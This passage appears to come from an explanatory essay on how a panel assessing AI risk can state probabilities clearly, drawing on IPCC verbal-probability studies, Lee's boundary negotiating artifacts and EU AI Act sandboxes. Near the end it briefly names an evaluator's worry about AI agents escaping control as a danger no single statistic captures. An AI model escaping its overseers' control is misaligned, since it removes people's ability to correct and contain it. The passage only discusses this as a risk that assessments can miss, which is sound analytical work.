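The economists put the chance of a collapse in employment at 10% with an AI system that does office work cheaply and 1% without one. The evaluators give such a system a 30% chance, so it adds 0.3 × 9, or 2.7 percentage points. This figure and the 1.2 points for an epidemic can be treated as the chances of a collapse and an epidemic that would not have happened without the AI systems being assessed. The chance of at least one is then between 2.7%, if the epidemic happens only in futures that also have the collapse, and 3.9%, if the two never occur together. All these numbers are invented, but the example shows that the panel can still give the minister a single range and say exactly which harms it covers.

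### Put numbers beside the words

If the panel reports its result as "very unlikely", readers may not understand the phrase as the panel intended. The IPCC's climate reports have long used phrases like this, each with an official range of probabilities, and David Budescu and his colleagues have studied how well readers understand them. Their first experiment, reported in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, by Budescu, Broomell and Por, compared readers' interpretations with the IPCC's ranges. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), summarises the results. Readers' numbers often did not match the official ranges, the meanings of different phrases overlapped, and some readers reversed the order of the phrases. Giving people the IPCC's conversion table helped only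 slightly.

For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the exercise with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. One sentence called more frequent heat waves "very likely", a phrase the IPCC uses for probabilities above 90%. According to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university, only a small minority understood it that way, and most people took it to mean around 70%. Printing the numbers beside the words worked much better than putting them in a separate table, and for the most extreme phrases it doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the official one.

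Budescu (2016) recommended that the IPCC adopt this practice and let authors give a narrower range when the evidence supports it. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, for instance, authors could write "likely (65%–75%)".

Specialists may also use different official scales for expressing probability in words. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66–100% at the IPCC, 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% at NATO. A climate economist, a food-safety biologist and a military analyst could each use the word correctly and still misunderstand one another.

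*Verbal probabilities* reports that many organisations nevertheless prefer words, partly because numbers can suggest false precision. A range such as "1–4%" largely avoids this problem because it shows the uncertainty. Words are also too coarse for rare disasters. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers everything up to 10%, but the hypothetical regulator deciding on three more months of testing needed to know whether the risk was above or below 5%.

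### Keep a document that people can argue over

Joseph Grinnell's collectors could work with scientists they hardly understood because he had already set the methods and designed the forms. A new panel on AI risk has no such standards. Charlotte Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, studied how people cooperate without them. Over more than a year, Lee spent more than 200 hours with a museum team that was designing a travelling exhibition about dogs. The curators, educators, designers and builders used documents to work out what they meant and who would decide what. Lee calls these documents boundary negotiating artifacts and describes five kinds:

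| Kind | Use | Example from the exhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | Organising one's own thoughts | A designer's journals |
| Inclusion | Proposing an idea to other groups | A sketch of a theater about dog myths |
| Compilation | Passing information from one group to another | A table matching pictures to labels |
| Structuring | Organising the whole project | Competing outlines of the exhibition |
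| Borrowed | Reusing another group's document in a way its makers did not expect | A builder's collages of cut-up plans and sketches |

A boundary object moves between groups fairly easily, but these documents needed explanation and sometimes caused conflict. An exhibit designer and an educator invented terms for their table of pictures, and then had to explain to the graphic artists how to read it. The curators regarded their long text as the plan for the exhibition, but the educators treated it as raw material and wrote their own outline. The outline soon replaced the text, and one curator was stunned to see whole concepts disappear.

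Lee suggests that such documents are most common in complex projects without an established routine, and a panel on AI risk fits that description. But Lee studied only one team and did not measure whether the documents improved the exhibition.

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) applies the idea to AI regulation. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, in which a company can develop an AI system under the supervision of a public authority. The paper argues that companies and authorities can use the sandboxes to negotiate what abstract legal requirements mean for a particular system. Engineers can't settle this alone, since a program that detects objects with 99% accuracy may be good enough for a security camera but not for spotting pedestrians from a driverless car.

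Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, designed software for this negotiation, with a catalogue of tests, a shared dashboard and automatic reports. They developed it in three rounds:

1. They described the concept to ten people at a technology event. Only the technical ones really understood it.
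2. They showed a prototype to 40 people at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop for authorities and EU initiatives. It was still too focused on technical testing.
3. They added checklists for lower-risk systems and a form for describing a system in plain terms, then showed the new version to 30 people in a session and 40 more in individual demonstrations. Both technical and non-technical users liked it.

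The feedback shows how easily specialists can design a "shared" tool that only they understand, but it is not evidence that the software leads to better decisions. The designers collected the feedback themselves and have not yet tried the software in a working sandbox. Their six-phase plan for using it there is only a proposal.

The panel could start with something simpler, such as a table with one row for each disputed term. Each row would give the current wording, how each field reads it, any unresolved objections and the date of the last change. Under "laboratory coach", the biologist might object that the volunteers in the trial received all their materials, but an attacker would have to obtain them. The row for "catastrophe" would record that the panel chose thresholds of 100,000 deaths and a ten-point fall in employment, and that others would be just as defensible.

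### What precise questions cost

A panel can easily overlook dangers that are hard to put into a question. The evaluator's worry about AI agents escaping control is missing from the three questions because no obvious statistic would settle it. A minister who reads "2.7% to 3.9%" may take that as the whole risk. The panel should name the missing danger next to the number, even if it can't estimate the danger's size.

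Precise wording can also make one field's view permanent. If the panel adopts the biologist's death count as its only measure of catastrophe, mass unemployment will look harmless. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn that fixing detailed standards for AI regulation too early can stop regulators from learning, and that participants with more money and expertise may shape the standards to suit themselves. They recommend a shared core that people can adapt to each use, with legal certainty as the long-term aim. Their argument is conceptual, but something similar happened on a small scale at the museum, when the educators' outline displaced the curators' text.

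Questions about AI also become outdated quickly. AI matched a top virology team years before most of the experts in the epidemic study expected it to. The definition of a laboratory coach could lose its relevance if robots take over the laboratory work, because the share of untrained volunteers who succeed by hand would no longer be a good measure of the danger.

If a panel rewrites a question, it can't compare the new answers with the old ones. When a question becomes outdated, the panel can instead add a new one and keep asking the old one alongside it for a few rounds.
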